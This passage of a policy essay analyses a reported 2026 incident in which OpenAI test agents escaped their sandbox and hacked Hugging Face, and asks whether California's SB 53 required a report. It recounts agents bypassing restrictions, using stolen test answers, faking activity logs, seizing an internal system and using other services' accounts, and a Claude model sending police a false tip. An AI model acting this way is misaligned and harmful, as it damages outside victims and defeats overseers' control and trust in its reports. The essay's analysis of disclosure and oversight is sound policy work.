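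OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented".

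No law required OpenAI to come forward, but by then silence would have been very risky. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, had a clue pointing to OpenAI and had reported the crime. In the inequality for a firm deciding whether to report, p, the chance of being found out, was close to 1. OpenAI's admission is therefore weak evidence of whether it would report an incident that nobody outside had noticed.

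In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment, and warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta and Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Until then, as in Dye's model, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had nothing to disclose or was withholding something.

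### Testing the break-in against SB 53

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the agents had hurt nobody. The fourth is deception by a model against its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted in July that the break-in met all the elements of this fourth kind.

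The law first requires that the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have just used every means available, and outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The case is stronger now that a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did so only to fool the test's automatic scoring, a lawyer could still argue that they had not deceived the people or tools monitoring them. The review came out 16 days after Snow told the hearing that the law didn't apply.

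The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text seems to support them, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether models would deceive it. The exclusion would be a much better fit for an earlier Anthropic test in which, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

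Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to meet, since the financial damage was limited and most improvements in AI models raise the potential for harm to some degree. But an incident can demonstrate increased risk without doing much damage, and the catastrophic risks covered by the act include large cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI described the break-in in its technical report as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and as a "critical shift" in security. That is decent evidence of increased risk, but the developer's lawyers make the first decision on whether to report, and they have little reason to interpret the requirement this way.

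Every element must be met, so modest doubts about each add up. If a lawyer put the chance of meeting each of the three at 70%, and they were independent, the chance of meeting all three would be only 34%. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer often can't know whether a model meant to deceive, or how dangerous an incident was, until someone has investigated, but the report is supposed to start that investigation.

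Even a required report would have added little. With a 15-day deadline running from July 20, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to file it, two weeks after its public announcement. The state would have received little more than a date and a short summary, and would have kept them confidential.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for routine attacks by criminals, which all companies face, because officials would learn little from reports of them. But in this case the company's own models attacked someone else, and such incidents are a much smaller category. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom said lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve.

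State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

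### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's opening summary (reproduced in beSpacific, 2026). Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own.

They revealed facts that only someone with access to OpenAI's records could have found. About 1,200 agents had discovered the messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR (2026) also describes agents that took part despite recognising that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

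The reviewers had much less freedom to examine the company. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13. METR says the investigation focused "mostly" on the shorter one. Both periods exclude the activity that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies.

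OpenAI could redact any non-public information. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the reviewers then corrected errors and changed the draft's emphasis and tone. The reviewers stated that, apart from the redactions they had flagged, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not vouch for OpenAI's own report because they had not seen it before it came out.

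The public therefore learned much about the agents from independent researchers, but had to rely on OpenAI for what its employees knew and when. OpenAI volunteered some embarrassing facts, including the decision in June to let the test continue, and conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals. But a company with something worse to hide could have set the same limits on its reviewers. METR has since called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, in which outsiders could run the models involved and analyse the training data. By then it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

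### Incidents that took longer to emerge

At the end of July, OpenAI described its models' use of accounts on other companies' services as "a small number of cases". On September 4 Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. Later that month newspapers reported that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health database and that others had tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, includes these incidents and also alleges that Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. By September 30 OpenAI had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed its agents' activity on federal government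 websites, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

In July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

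The false tip would not have been reportable under SB 53, because it injured nobody and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. The police could also have reported it, since they had the evidence from the start, but the tip had been marked as spam and nothing about it showed that an AI had written it. Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to report the attack, because it is a technical company that uses AI to monitor its own systems, and the attack was large. A victim who receives a single odd message or notices one strange login will usually have nothing useful to report.

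### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed it on September 30. The day before he announced the subpoena, reports surfaced that the FTC was probably escalating its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

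In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The company had given assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He adds that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In OpenAI's technical report, however, its own staff made the connection and then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not understand what had happened until days after the attack ended.

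Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. It had published only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. If both figures are right, OpenAI had not published at least 66% of the incidents it knew about (1 − 27 ÷ 80). This is the closest figure yet to a benchmark for an AI developer, but it is rough because the figures come from one side in a lawsuit, some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI can count only the incidents it detected.

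The investigation obtained a number from OpenAI but few details. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. So even the attorney general's subpoenas had not produced a full list by November, though a judge may now be able to compel one.

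Bonta based the case on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, the only laws cited in the complaint's caption, rather than on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A breach of SB 53 could therefore in principle support a claim under it, but the complaint's introduction does not allege a breach. Some of the accusations involve duties similar to those in SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

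The older laws may have been more useful because Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53 mainly provides for a penalty. He seeks fines of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

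OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, the independent review it had commissioned and its notices to affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

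Pusateri has a point, because OpenAI itself had published the best evidence that its staff missed warnings, and other developers may conclude that candour will be used against them. But Bonta's complaints about misleading assurances and withheld records concern what OpenAI did not disclose. The advocacy groups' lawsuit, filed four days earlier, avoids singling out OpenAI by also naming Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business.

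### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. OpenAI had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

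Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suggested that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from competition because smaller companies would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring, though he accepted that the rules might also be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI itself had told Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not.

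The suspicion is reasonable, but the advantage would be small as long as SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million, because rivals above that threshold, such as Google and Anthropic, can afford monitoring. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's definition would include the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the false police tip, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal system or a model that deceived its developer without affecting another organisation.

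### What a lower trigger would have added

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Under such a rule, OpenAI's staff would have had several events to report before the break-in. The table shows when those reports would have been due under California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have adopted.

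| What OpenAI's staff noticed | Due in 15 days | Due in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26: agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | June 10 | May 29 |
| June 27: alert traced to the hacking test | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5: agents in control of an internal system | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20: link to the Hugging Face break-in | August 4 | July 23 |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. By then, the state would have received reports of only the May events under a 15-day deadline, but three reports under a 72-hour deadline.

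Those reports might not have prevented the attack. The employees who decided in June that the test could continue might also have decided that the alert wasn't worth reporting. Cal OES has no power to stop a test, and a confidential report would not have warned Hugging Face unless officials had passed on some of the information. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should be able to share such information with vulnerable companies. With the reports, the state could at least have questioned OpenAI a month before the break-in, and it would have had dates that did not depend on the company's later account.

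The extra paperwork looks manageable. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or fewer than two per working day. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice first and the details later, so that engineers can deal with the problem before writing about it.

A lower trigger would also reward developers that fail to notice incidents, unless the law required them to look. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training would reduce this problem, so the two proposals would work better together.

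Lowering the reporting trigger would matter most for developers that have published nothing. Under the present trigger, a company whose agents break into someone else's systems can usually stay silent without violating any reporting law. A lower trigger would make that silence illegal. California's general whistleblower statute would then protect an employee who revealed the unreported break-in, because the employee would be reporting a violation of law.
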